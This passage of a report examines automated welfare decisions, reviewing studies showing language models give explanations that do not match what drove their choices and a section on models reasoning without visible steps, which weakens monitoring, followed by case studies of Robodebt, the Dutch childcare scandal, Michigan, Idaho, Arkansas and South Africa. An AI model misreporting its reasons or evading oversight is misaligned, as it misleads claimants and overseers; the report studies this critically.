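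The formula predicted the choices correctly about 80 per cent of the time, so the models were not choosing at random. But the attribute the models named matched the one from the formula only about 61 per cent of the time. The formula is a reconstruction and may be wrong about which attribute drove a choice. Even so, the gap suggests that a model can behave consistently without reliably reporting what its behaviour depends on.

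The explanations can help an agency understand roughly how its software treats claims. But a claimant needs to know whether one particular letter left out something that mattered, and can't tell that from how reliable the explanations are on average.

### Asking what would have changed the result

A claimant might instead ask the language model for a counterfactual, such as how much lower their savings would have had to be for them to qualify. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on such questions. Each model judged, for example, whether a house would sell for more than $1.5 million, then tried to change the description to reverse its own judgement. The researchers checked each change by submitting the new description in a new conversation. They had already collected the model's judgement on every possible combination of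 details, so they knew the smallest change that would have worked.

When the models were free to change anything, their answers usually reversed the judgement but changed far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 always reversed the judgement, but when it had to describe a house above the price limit, it gave the largest house with the most rooms and floors in 46 per cent of cases. This is like telling a claimant just above the savings limit that they would have qualified for a benefit with no savings, no income and five children.

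When asked for the smallest possible change, the models often suggested one too small to reverse the judgement. On a task about predicting income, the share of answers that reversed it fell from 97 to 36 per cent on average. No model found the exact smallest change more than 32 per cent of the time on any task. A claimant could follow such advice and still get the same result.

An office can avoid the problem by submitting an altered file and seeing what the model decides, as it would with any other decision software, instead of asking the model to predict its own decision. Mayne and colleagues checked the models' answers this way.

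### Different explanations for different people

Two people may get the same decision but explanations that are not equally useful. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) opens with an invented example in which a hiring system rejects two equally qualified candidates. It tells one which experience is missing and invites them to reapply. It tells the other only that they do not appear to meet the requirements, which gives that candidate nothing specific to answer.

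Veldanda gave five models 80 pairs of scenarios in hiring, medicine, credit and law that differed only in the person's demographic details, usually a name. Each scenario stated the decision, and the model only had to justify it. The two explanations in a pair differed by 30 words on average and by about two school grades in reading difficulty. Differences in length were almost six times as large for Qwen3 32B as for Llama 3.3 70B.

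All the differences were statistically significant, but this means little because Veldanda tested whether the size of each difference, regardless of direction, was above zero. Almost any two texts would pass this test, including two letters about the same person. The study also found no single group that always received worse explanations. It shows that wording can change with a name and gives agencies a way to measure this, but it is not strong evidence that models systematically explain less to minorities.

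For each scenario, Veldanda also asked the models to justify the opposite decision, and they nearly always did. If an official has already decided to refuse a claim and asks a model to justify the refusal, getting a justification is no evidence that the decision was right, because the model could also have justified an award.

When a decision changed, the explanation changed more for some people than for others. Instructing the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain equally well to everyone, narrowed this gap by 78 to 95 per cent but had no significant effect on differences in style.

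### Removing what the explanation leaves out

An agency can try to stop a model from using factors that its stated reasons omit. Luo and colleagues proposed removing those factors from the file. The model first gives an answer and an explanation. A second model then lists the facts in the question, identifies which ones the explanation cites as reasons, and deletes the rest. The original model answers the edited question in a new conversation, without seeing its first attempt. If a draft refusal cites the shift worker's payslips but not their birthplace, the model must decide again without the birthplace.

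The study used questions that included a planted opinion about the right answer. It compared each fact's actual effect on the answer with how often the explanation cited that fact. A correlation of 1 between the two would mean they always rise and fall together.

| Measure | Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to ignore opinions | Uncited facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between effect and citation | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
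| | Gemma-4-12B | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Gain in predicting the model | Qwen3.5-9B | −8% | −3% | 21% |
| | Gemma-4-12B | −19% | 8% | 13% |

These are large improvements, but the test conditions favoured the method. The researchers tested one model on 100 questions and the other on 86, choosing only questions where the opinion had changed the answer. The opinion was also a separate sentence that software could easily delete. Deleting a birthplace from a benefit file still leaves the name, the language of the letters and the neighbourhood, any of which can act as a proxy for it.

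A greater difficulty is that the method changes the answer to fit the explanation. This is sensible if the fact missing from the explanation should not count, as with gender in hiring. But a draft explanation may also omit a disability that entitles the claimant to more money. Deleting that fact would make the explanation more faithful but the decision worse. An agency would need a list of facts that the software may never remove, based on the law and not on the model's explanations.

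### Answers without visible reasoning

Written reasoning is most informative when a model cannot solve the problem without it, and recent models need it less. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Without writing out its working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models, according to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

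OpenAI's researchers observed the same trend in models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that they attribute it partly to the models' growing ability and partly to design choices and efforts to save computing power. Long written reasoning costs more and takes longer, which matters to an agency processing thousands of claims.

Comparing a claimant's income with a limit is far easier than solving a problem that takes a good student 40 minutes. A current model may well need no written steps for a routine claim, so any steps it writes may have had little influence on the answer. An agency also can't simply look up how faithful a model's reasoning is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, although Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results.

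### From loans to benefits

None of these experiments used real benefit claims. The loan and admissions files were synthetic, and all the job applications were for the same software engineering role. The models are also older than the best ones an agency could buy now. The biases may therefore be quite different in size and direction in welfare work. In all three tasks that Arcuschin and colleagues studied, the unverbalised biases on gender and ethnicity favoured women and minorities, whereas Rotterdam's model gave higher risk scores to women and to people with poor Dutch. The loan results on proficient English and formal writing look more relevant, because people who apply for benefits often have to describe their circumstances in a second language.

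The legal test also matters. Where a claim depends only on a fixed income limit, an official can recalculate the result without the model's reasoning. An undisclosed influence can more easily affect the decision where the law requires judgement about, for instance, whether a claimant's account is credible, hardship is severe or a child is at risk. One fact can also support opposite conclusions on these questions, as the debt ratio did.

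The reason for caution carries over best to benefit decisions, because an agency would use the same kind of model, and the model would generate its explanations in the same way. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating these explanations as arguments for a person to evaluate, not as reports of how the model decided. An official who checks a draft explanation against the file and the law, and keeps only what they support, can give a sound justification even if the draft does not reflect how the model decided. But the official must also look for relevant facts that the draft omits.

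Language models can also be tested this way. An agency could take closed cases, change one trait in each, and compare both the recommendations and the draft letters. It would need many pairs, because a handful would not reveal an effect of three or four percentage points. A claimant has only one file. Rotterdam's model always gave the same record the same score, so changing only the gender in Sara's record could show whether it had raised her score. But a language model may answer differently the next time, so even a claimant who could resubmit the file under another name would not know whether the name had made the difference.

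## Debts raised by computer in Australia and the Netherlands

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to reclaim benefits from people it suspected of under-reporting their earnings. Its main calculation was a division by 26, which is far simpler than a language model's computation. In *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney (2026) counts 794,000 debts without a legal basis, raised against 526,000 people.

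### A true annual total and a false fortnight

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit depends on what they earned in that fortnight. Employers report each worker's pay to the tax office as an annual total. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how Robodebt's software spread a person's annual total evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit. If the average was higher, the agency invited the person to show that the report had been correct, and demanded repayment if they failed to do so.

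In an invented case, a warehouse worker earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 on benefit, correctly reporting no income. Suppose that the full benefit is $800 a fortnight, and that recipients can earn $100 before they lose 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. The worker's annual pay is $26,000, so the software assumes $1,000 in every fortnight:

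assumed overpayment per fortnight = 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $450

debt = 13 × 450 = $5,850

The worker owes nothing. Both records are accurate, since the worker earned $26,000 that year and nothing while on benefit. They conflict only when the software turns the annual figure into a fortnightly one.

People with the same annual income can owe very different debts. In the table below, everyone earns $26,000 in the year, spends 13 fortnights on benefit and reports no income during those fortnights.

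| Actual pay per fortnight on benefit | Actual pay per fortnight off benefit | True overpayment | Debt by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2,000 | $0 | $5,850 |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $5,850 | $5,850 |
| $1,500 | $500 | $9,100 | $5,850 |

Averaging gives the right answer only for the person with steady pay. It charges the honest worker the same amount as two people who hid their earnings, and it lets one of those two keep $3,250. The lawyer Joel Townsend explains in LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* that an annual figure cannot show that a person was overpaid in a particular fortnight.

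The assumption of steady pay suited this group poorly. Peter Whiteford, who examined averaging for the later public inquiry, writes on Austaxpolicy that averaging doesn't suit people without standard full-time hours, or students, whose academic year spans two tax years. Carney says that data the departments already held contradicted the assumption.

Robodebt's method was as easy to follow as the CalFresh income test. An official who told the warehouse worker that the debt was calculated from an average income of $1,000 a fortnight would have given a faithful explanation. But that explanation could not justify the debt, because Australian law required the agency to use actual fortnightly income.

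### Silence as proof

Australian officials had long compared tax records with benefit records to find cases worth checking. Victoria Legal Aid explains that before the automated Robodebt scheme, officials asked the recipient about a discrepancy and, if they got no answer, obtained the fortnightly figures from the employer or bank. Robodebt dropped the inquiry to the employer or bank. The agency had calculated about 20,000 debts a year by hand, and Robodebt could raise that many in a week.

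Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that did not explain why or how a debt had arisen and, for certain periods, did not include a telephone number. To disprove a debt, recipients often needed payslips and bank statements that were several years old, because the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 tax year. The department had legal powers to demand those documents itself.

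Lawyers call this a reversal of the burden of proof. An authority that claims a debt must normally prove it, but under Robodebt the agency presumed the debt and left the recipient to disprove it. The warehouse worker's debt is zero if the worker sends in the payslips, but $5,850 if the worker has lost them or never sees the letter because it went to an old address. Failing to reply therefore helped determine the debt, although it is not evidence of what anyone earned.

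The government had a fair argument for asking recipients first. Recipients have a duty to report their income and usually know more about it than the agency does, and some had been overpaid. But this argument does not justify treating an unanswered question as proof of overpayment, particularly when the agency could have asked the employer.

Recipients also could not easily find out what they had to disprove. Carney reports that the details of the method remained unclear even to the legal aid solicitors and the senior barrister who took the scheme to the Federal Court. The usual defence of secrecy, that fraudsters would adapt, is weak here because the annual totals came from employers, and recipients could not have hidden any pay by knowing about the division by 26.

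### Hundreds of lost cases

People could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reconsidered official decisions afresh. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the public inquiry's finding that in 431 cases from 2016 onwards, the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt based on averaging was accurate. In another 114, the tribunal accepted averaging in the circumstances. Carney gives a lower figure of about 210 for first-tier rulings that the scheme itself was unlawful. Carney himself sat on the tribunal and gave the first of five such rulings on 8 March 2017, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

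The government did not appeal against any of the 210 rulings. The first tier sat in private and did not publish its reasons, whereas an appeal to the second tier would have led to a public hearing and a public ruling. Carney and the inquiry both concluded that officials deliberately avoided appeals because a public defeat might have ended the scheme. Without an appeal, the agency could accept a defeat in one case and keep using the same method in others. Carney had already complained in AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018) that the government never set out its legal argument, either publicly or before the tribunal.

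The 114 rulings in the government's favour show that tribunal members did not all see the method as plainly unlawful. But such disagreement is a reason to ask a higher court. The Federal Court later made this point, saying that the government could have spared many people hardship by heeding the tribunal or appealing against its decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the passage.

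Carney calculates that only about one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal. Recipients first had to go through two rounds of internal review, and officials sometimes delayed or refused to make the formal decision needed for an outside appeal.

Bodies with the power to check the scheme also received false accounts of it. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be lawful, but the proposal that Cabinet ministers considered in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was operating lawfully, and the department resumed it after a pause.

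In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled colleagues at the Department of Social Services who were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared four other people, including Scott Morrison, the minister who authorised work on the proposal and later became prime minister. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

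### The Amato case and the settlements

Deanna Amato, a client of Victoria Legal Aid, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The agency conceded that she had been overpaid by only $1.48 and cancelled the rest. Her lawyers argued that the law requires debts to be calculated from actual fortnightly income, and that a person's failure to engage does not make up for an inaccurate calculation. On 27 November 2019 the court declared her debt unlawful. According to Carney, the agency's decision was irrational in law because it had no evidence capable of proving the debt.

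The Solicitor-General had advised the government in September that parts of the averaging process broke social security law. The government then announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone, cancel existing debts that relied on it and repay what it had collected. Repayments and write-offs came to $1.751 billion. The Amato ruling left open whether some recipients owed money. Some probably had hidden earnings, like two of the three people in the table, but an average could not identify them.

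The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry set up by a new government, examined how the scheme came about and made 57 recommendations. In its report, the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). It concluded that the scheme was flawed from the start and frequently produced inaccurate results.

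Compensation for the harm is separate from repayment of money the government should never have taken. A class action that settled in 2021 led to payments of about $112 million in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The claimants' lawyers appealed in September 2024, after the Royal Commission had reported, and negotiated a second settlement. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) valued it at $548.5 million and gave group members until 6 March 2026 to register. The court approved the settlement, which includes a further $475 million in compensation, on 23 June 2026. Carney puts the total cost of repayments, write-offs and settlements at about $2.4 billion.

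### What Australia has changed since

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Departments would have to explain in plain language how a system works, give people a clear way to seek review, and release their business rules and algorithms for independent scrutiny. A separate body would monitor and audit the systems.

Australia's government has moved furthest on appeals. A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. It can publish anonymised reasons for important first-tier rulings and refer recurring problems to ministers, departments and an advisory council. Departments have three months to report their response. The tribunal had finished more than 4,300 social security cases by June 2025, and had published rulings in about 100 of them by the end of July. A 2025 law also requires officials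 to assist the Ombudsman.

Reform of automated decision-making has been slower. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* reports more than 40 submissions to a consultation that began in November 2024. In July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to develop a framework for federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), introduced on 7 September, would make such a framework compulsory. Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) acknowledges that the government was unlikely to support the bill. The government said it was still consulting on its own version.

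From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must disclose when a computer program uses personal information to make, or play a substantial part in making, decisions that could significantly affect someone. Carney points out that this covers the use of automation but not how it works. A policy could meet this requirement by telling the warehouse worker that debts were calculated automatically, without mentioning the averaging. The Royal Commission also wanted to abolish the blanket exemption for Cabinet documents in freedom of information law, but the government has kept it.

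Carney tests the reforms by imagining a scheme with every feature of Robodebt except its illegality. Individuals would have a better chance of correcting their own debts, but since so few people appeal, Carney doubts that these cases would stop the scheme. This view has some support. From April 2022, automated cancellations of jobseekers' payments did not match the law. Tribunal cases did not reveal the problem, but the department eventually noticed it and paused the cancellations.

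### A Dutch model and the officials who used it

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the state wrongly pursued thousands of parents for money or accused them of fraud. A risk model involved in the scandal scored new and changed applications for childcare and rent benefits between April 2013 and November 2019. Every month, the benefits agency, then part of the tax authority, sent the highest-scoring cases to officials, who decided whether to pay. The model did not calculate debts or decide who had to repay.

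According to the agency's follow-up study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the model selected almost 93,000 applications from more than 80,000 people, and officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. About 5,500 of the people selected have since been officially recognised as victims of the scandal.

The model used nationality as an indicator for childcare benefit from at least March 2016 until October 2018. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, judged this unlawful and discriminatory in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The benefits agency had also used nationality separately from the model, in its work on organised fraud. In 2021 the authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for these and related violations. Removing nationality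 may not have ended the discrimination, because an analysis in 2022 found that another indicator, based on age and the citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect. The people the model selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

Agency staff compared 1,200 of the files selected by the model with 1,200 from other checks to find out whether officials treated the model's selections more harshly. Two outside professors reviewed the design and results. The comparison group for rent benefit turned out to be unsuitable. The childcare comparison group was parents the agency had checked because they received large amounts.

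| Childcare benefit files (600 in each group) | Selected by the model | Selected for a large benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information sent | 448 | 499 |
| No full reply | 221 | 197 |
| Reminder sent after no full reply | 71 | 14 |
| All later changes marked for a manual check | 233 | 186 |
| Added to the fraud register within a year | 17 | 24 |
| Later recognised as victims (of 500) | 146 | 145 |

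The study found no sign that officials were generally harsher on cases the model selected. The parents in these cases were about as likely to be victims as the other parents in the study, which suggests that much of the harm came from what officials did after opening a file. But the researchers chose equal numbers of files with each outcome, such as a stopped or an unchanged benefit, so their sample cannot show which selection method led to more cuts. They also did not assess whether any selection or decision was right.

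Equal treatment after selection would not make the system fair, because

chance of harm = chance of selection × chance of harm once selected

The study compares only how officials treated parents after the model had selected them. If the model selected foreign parents twice as often as Dutch parents, and officials then treated everyone selected equally harshly, foreign parents would still suffer twice as much harm.

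As in Australia, people could lose their benefit because they had not replied. In a sample of 100 childcare cases in which the model had selected the application and officials had stopped the benefit, the agency had requested information in 92. It received no full reply in 88 of those 92 and sent only six reminders. The law required the agency to send a reminder and give people another chance to reply before stopping a benefit, but under some of its procedures the agency stopped the benefit at the same time as it sent the reminder. A high rate of stopped benefits is therefore poor evidence that the model had selected people who were not entitled to them.

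### A label that recorded the size of a debt

The agency also labelled some parents as having acted with "intent or gross negligence". It could then refuse them a personal repayment plan, so they had to repay the money much faster. The agency applied the label to 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare applications the model selected, or about 12 per cent, but to under 1 per cent of the rent benefit applications it selected.

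Officials could apply the label if they suspected that someone had knowingly given false information, or if information was missing. During some periods, they applied it automatically to any debt above a certain amount. The label then described the parent's state of mind, but officials were applying it because of the debt's size, so it was an unsound explanation even if the parent had acted in bad faith.

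The fraud register was a separate system that the tax authority used to record signs of possible fraud. The authority shut it down in February 2020 because it broke data protection law. In the study's sample, the authority added few people to the register within a year of a check, and people the model selected were no more likely to be added. The study looked only at consequences visible in the authority's own files, so it does not rule out harm elsewhere.

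The size of the debts depended largely on the law and how it was interpreted. Until late 2019, the agency and the courts held that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs were entitled to none of the benefit. Suppose a parent received €9,000 in benefit, owed the nursery €1,000 as their own share and could prove payment of only €900. The agency would reclaim the whole €9,000 because of the €100 gap. This rule determined the debt without any model, so a parent selected by a fairer model would have owed the same amount.

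When parents asked for their files to contest such decisions, the agency gave some of them pages with most of the text blacked out. The public learned how the model worked only after parliament asked for its release.

A dedicated recovery organisation now compensates parents, including those whose problems began with the model. Recognised victims are entitled to at least €30,000. As of December 2024, the government had not decided whether people should receive anything specifically because the model had selected them. The agency has ruled out using the old model again except for research, but it was testing a new one for rent benefit.

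### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and let software decide that people had committed fraud. Its system, MiDAS, began judging cases in October 2013 and also re-examined claims from the previous six years. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, the state acknowledged that 93 per cent of the findings that no person had reviewed were wrong. By then it had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings up to August 2015 were false, a lower share because the total included reviewed cases and the state had not finished checking. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reports that the system added large penalties automatically. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*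 (2017) reports that the state auditor found the notices inadequate, so that people could not appeal in time. The State of Michigan (2022) agreed to pay $20 million to settle claims that it had seized property without due process, the constitutional right to notice and a fair hearing. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports about 3,000 claimants, a small fraction of those falsely accused.

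### What an honest letter would have changed

The Australian agency told people that they owed money because they had earned more than they reported. This was false for the warehouse worker, and one more sentence would have exposed the error: "We have assumed that you earned the same amount in every fortnight of the year." Many recipients could have said from memory, without payslips, whether that was true. Lawyers could also have seen, years before the Amato case, that the flaw affected everyone with irregular pay.

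In the Netherlands, 441 of the 448 requests for information sent to childcare applicants in the model's group clearly listed the documents the agency needed. A parent could supply them all and still not learn that a model had chosen the file, or that an official had marked all future changes for checking. If the agency had disclosed the role of nationality, parents would have had strong grounds for a discrimination complaint, but the parent with the €100 gap would still have owed €9,000 under the law as the courts then read it.

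To contest the label of intent or gross negligence, a parent needed to know the debt amount above which the agency applied it automatically. The parent could then have shown that the agency had inferred dishonesty from the size of the debt alone.

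## Challenging cuts and refusals in court in Idaho, Arkansas and South Africa

Robodebt's letters often failed to explain how a debt had arisen. In the United States, a benefit agency that sends such a letter can lose in court over it even if its calculation is right. The rule goes back to *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may not end welfare payments before giving the recipient adequate notice and a hearing.

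### What a usable notice contains

New York City had let recipients object in writing before it stopped their payments, but not appear in person. The Court considered writing an unrealistic option for people with little schooling and no professional help. It required timely notice of the reasons, and a hearing at which the recipient could speak, question witnesses and bring a lawyer. An impartial official had to base the decision only on the law and the evidence from the hearing, and give reasons. Justice Hugo Black dissented, arguing that governments would become slower to approve anyone if removing people took so long. The Court gave such burdens on government more weight in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which allowed the government to stop disability insurance payments before a hearing. Courts now weigh what the person stands to lose, how much extra procedures would reduce mistakes, and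 the burden those procedures would place on the government.

The San Diego food assistance case described earlier illustrates the procedure. According to the hearing record that Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla reproduce, the county sent a notice on 30 June 2020 that benefits would end on 31 July. The claimant asked for a hearing within a week, so the payments continued until the decision, though the claimant might have to repay them. At the hearing, which it won, the county explained how it had calculated the monthly total, starting with 14 hours of work a week at $12 an hour. The claimant accepted the figures but had understood that unemployment insurance would not count as income.

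Even this notice gave an incomplete reason. It stated that gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one, but that year the limit was $1,354 for most households and $2,082 for some that qualified under a separate rule. The claimant's income was above both, but someone with $1,800, between the two limits, could not have told from that sentence which one the county had applied.

Federal rules for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, require an agency to state the specific reasons for a cut, the regulation that supports it and how to get a hearing. When software sets the amount, the recipient also needs to know which facts the software used and what has changed since the last decision.

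### Idaho's budget tool

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for support that lets adults with developmental disabilities live in the community. Each year an assessor recorded a person's needs on a standard form, and a formula called the budget tool used the answers to set a maximum budget. In 2011 many budgets fell, and the notices gave the new figure without explaining why it was lower. Participants sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, and their case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, grew to cover about 4,000 people.

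An invented budget shows how much a bare total leaves out.

| Item | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic amount | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Help with eating | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Supervision at night | $12,000 | $0 |
| Total | $39,000 | $27,000 |

The totals show the participant only that the budget has fallen by $12,000. The full list shows that the assessor no longer recorded a need for supervision at night, and a parent or carer can dispute that omission. But the list does not show whether $9,000 is a sound estimate of the cost of help with eating.

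Such faults became known only after the participants' lawyers obtained the formula, which the state had withheld as a trade secret until the court ordered it to hand it over. According to Richard Eppink, one of those lawyers, the state had built the formula from past records but had discarded about two-thirds of them because of data-entry errors and nonsensical values. The remaining third may not have resembled the people whose budgets the formula would set. Eppink also reported that the state's own tests had produced unexplained differences between regions.

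The federal court first barred the department from cutting budgets without better notices, and an appeals court upheld that order in 2015. In March 2016 Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled that the tool was too unreliable to satisfy due process. He ordered the department to correct the tool and test it regularly, improve its notices, and make sure participants had someone suitable to help them appeal. In a settlement the court approved in 2017, Idaho agreed to involve participants in developing a new method. The ruling did not forbid formulas, and a state with a limited budget has good reason to want one, since it can give people with the same needs the same support.

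### Errors that came out under questioning in Arkansas

Arkansas relied heavily on that argument. Until 2016, nurses in the state's home-care programme used their own judgement to set how many hours of help each person received, and the state thought this gave similar people different amounts. It replaced their judgement with an algorithm that used answers to a long questionnaire to put each person in one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Some people gained hours, but others lost much of their care although their condition had not improved. The plaintiffs in the *Ledgerwood* litigation lost 43 per cent of their hours on average, and people who asked why often heard only that the computer had decided.

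Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, questioned officials and the algorithm's designer under oath. Their testimony revealed that the company that installed the software had used a version without diabetes-related problems. The software also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. De Liban also found misleading answers in the assessments. One assessor had recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person had lost the foot.

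A recipient could have spotted the wrong answer about the foot by reading the assessment, but nobody could have found the cerebral palsy error that way, because the file recorded the condition correctly and the software used it incorrectly. A letter listing cerebral palsy among the facts considered would have looked complete.

In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in the plaintiffs' favour. In May 2018 a trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the state from using the algorithm because it had not properly informed the public before adopting it, not because of the errors. The plaintiffs therefore did not have to prove that each of their own allocations was wrong. But the ruling left open whether a court would have allowed an algorithm with the same errors if the state had announced it properly. Arkansas moved to a different system in 2019.

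### Bank deposits as income in South Africa

South Africa uses automated checks to decide each month whether millions of people receive the Social Relief of Distress grant, which the government introduced in May 2020 for unemployed adults during the pandemic. The High Court judgment on the grant, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), describes how the rules later tightened. Under regulations of April 2022, people could apply only online. Software checked their income against government databases and their bank accounts, and if the two disagreed, the bank check prevailed.

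Between March and April 2022, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. About 69 per cent of applications succeeded in both months, so approvals fell because fewer people applied, not because a higher share were refused. The regulations had also set a lower income limit of R350 a month, which may have put some people off, so the figures do not show how much of the drop was due to moving everything online. The limit later rose to R624, and the grant is now R370 a month.

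A check of an applicant's bank account can show a deposit but not its purpose. In Daily Maverick, Busisiwe Kamolane-Kgadima and Blossom Matizirofa, whose legal centre represented a group that joined the case to assist the court, give the example of an unemployed person who collects money from relatives for an aunt's funeral. The system refuses the grant because of the deposits. Loans and money held for someone without an account cause the same problem.

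The organisations that brought the case, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, also complained that the check counted money transferred within a household twice. Suppose one partner earns R1,000 and sends R700 to the other to buy food for both. Their accounts show R1,700 coming in, although the household earned only R1,000. The second partner appears to exceed the R624 limit without having earned anything.

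Database checks can also fail because the records are wrong. Mark Gaffley, a legal scholar, writes in an article carried by allAfrica that the databases were outdated and full of errors, so they probably showed some unemployed people as having jobs.

In the funeral case, citing the deposit is a faithful explanation of the refusal, because the deposit caused it. Whether the deposit also justifies the refusal depends on the legal meaning of "income". The organisations wanted the court to count as income only money that people receive regularly from work, business or investments, and regular support to which they have a legal right. Their lawyer said the agency in effect counted any money in the account.

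### An appeal that repeats the check

People the system refused could appeal online, but they could not submit anything that was not already in their application, as the government's lawyers conceded in the High Court. The person with the funeral money, for example, could not have sent in messages from relatives. Twala concluded that an appeal should be a complete rehearing with new evidence. People must also file a separate appeal for each month they were refused, because the agency assesses the grant monthly, according to Briefly News' *SASSA SRD Grant Declined?*.

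The organisations argued that database checks wrongly excluded 33 per cent of people and that 99 per cent of appeals failed, according to allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026). These figures come from one side of the case, and even if the 99 per cent is accurate, we can infer little from it about whether the original refusals were right. An appeal that runs the same check on the same data will reject almost everyone, including people the first check wrongly refused.

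On 23 January 2025 Twala ruled for the organisations. Daily Maverick's *High court declares SRD grant regulations unconstitutional* (2025) reports that the court adopted their narrower definition of income and struck down the rule allowing the database checks. The court also rejected the bank checks and the online-only process. A summary by the law firm Fasken, *breaking barriers high court declares srd grant rules unconstitutional* (2025), adds that people must be able to present new evidence when they appeal. The court also ordered the government to plan for gradual increases in the grant and the income limit.

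Twala also found that the online-only process had an "ulterior purpose". The regulations capped total payments at the budgeted amount. According to the passages quoted in Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026), officials had stayed within the cap by using procedural barriers to keep out people who qualified. If that is right, a letter refusing someone because of a bank deposit could be accurate, but the applicant could not have learned from it the main reason for the system's design.

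### The government's case on appeal

The government appealed, which suspended the ruling. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. It had not yet ruled when the Department of Social Development told parliament that the wait was delaying its plans for a permanent income grant, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*.

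GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports the government's arguments. The National Treasury said the changes could cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year, and that a court should not direct how the government spends its money. Its lawyer, Gilbert Marcus, defended the checks as a normal safeguard against fraud and said any system handling millions of applications involves compromises. Herman van Eeden, for the department and the benefits agency, said about 15 million people were on the system and processing them by hand would cause "administrative paralysis". The grant is temporary and awarded month by month, so the checks have to be quick.

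The judges pressed the government on people who cannot afford a phone. Marcus pointed to self-help kiosks, call centres and outreach programmes. Jason Brickhill, for the organisations, replied that in-person applications would be an extra option for a minority, not a replacement for the online system. He also argued that the government could control costs openly by changing who qualifies, but not through arbitrary exclusions.

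The argument about scale is a good reason to automate the first check, but a weaker reason to limit what people can submit afterwards, since only some will appeal. Van Eeden accepted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have their information corrected. That may work for someone a database still lists as employed, if the agency updates the record before rerunning the check. It does not help the person with the funeral money, whose bank record is already correct.

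If the government loses, it wants at least 12 months to respond before the regulations become invalid. GroundUp's *SRD grant increase is “simply unaffordable” says Treasury* reports the government's warning that, without this delay, the checks would end immediately and leave the grant open to fraud.

### Why single appeals miss shared faults

Suppose a coding error wrongly cuts 10,000 people's care hours, and one in 50 of them appeals. If the 200 appeals are divided among 40 hearing officers, each officer sees about five, scattered among hundreds of unrelated disputes, and may reasonably treat them as separate mistakes. Even if every appeal succeeds, 9,800 people still have the wrong hours.

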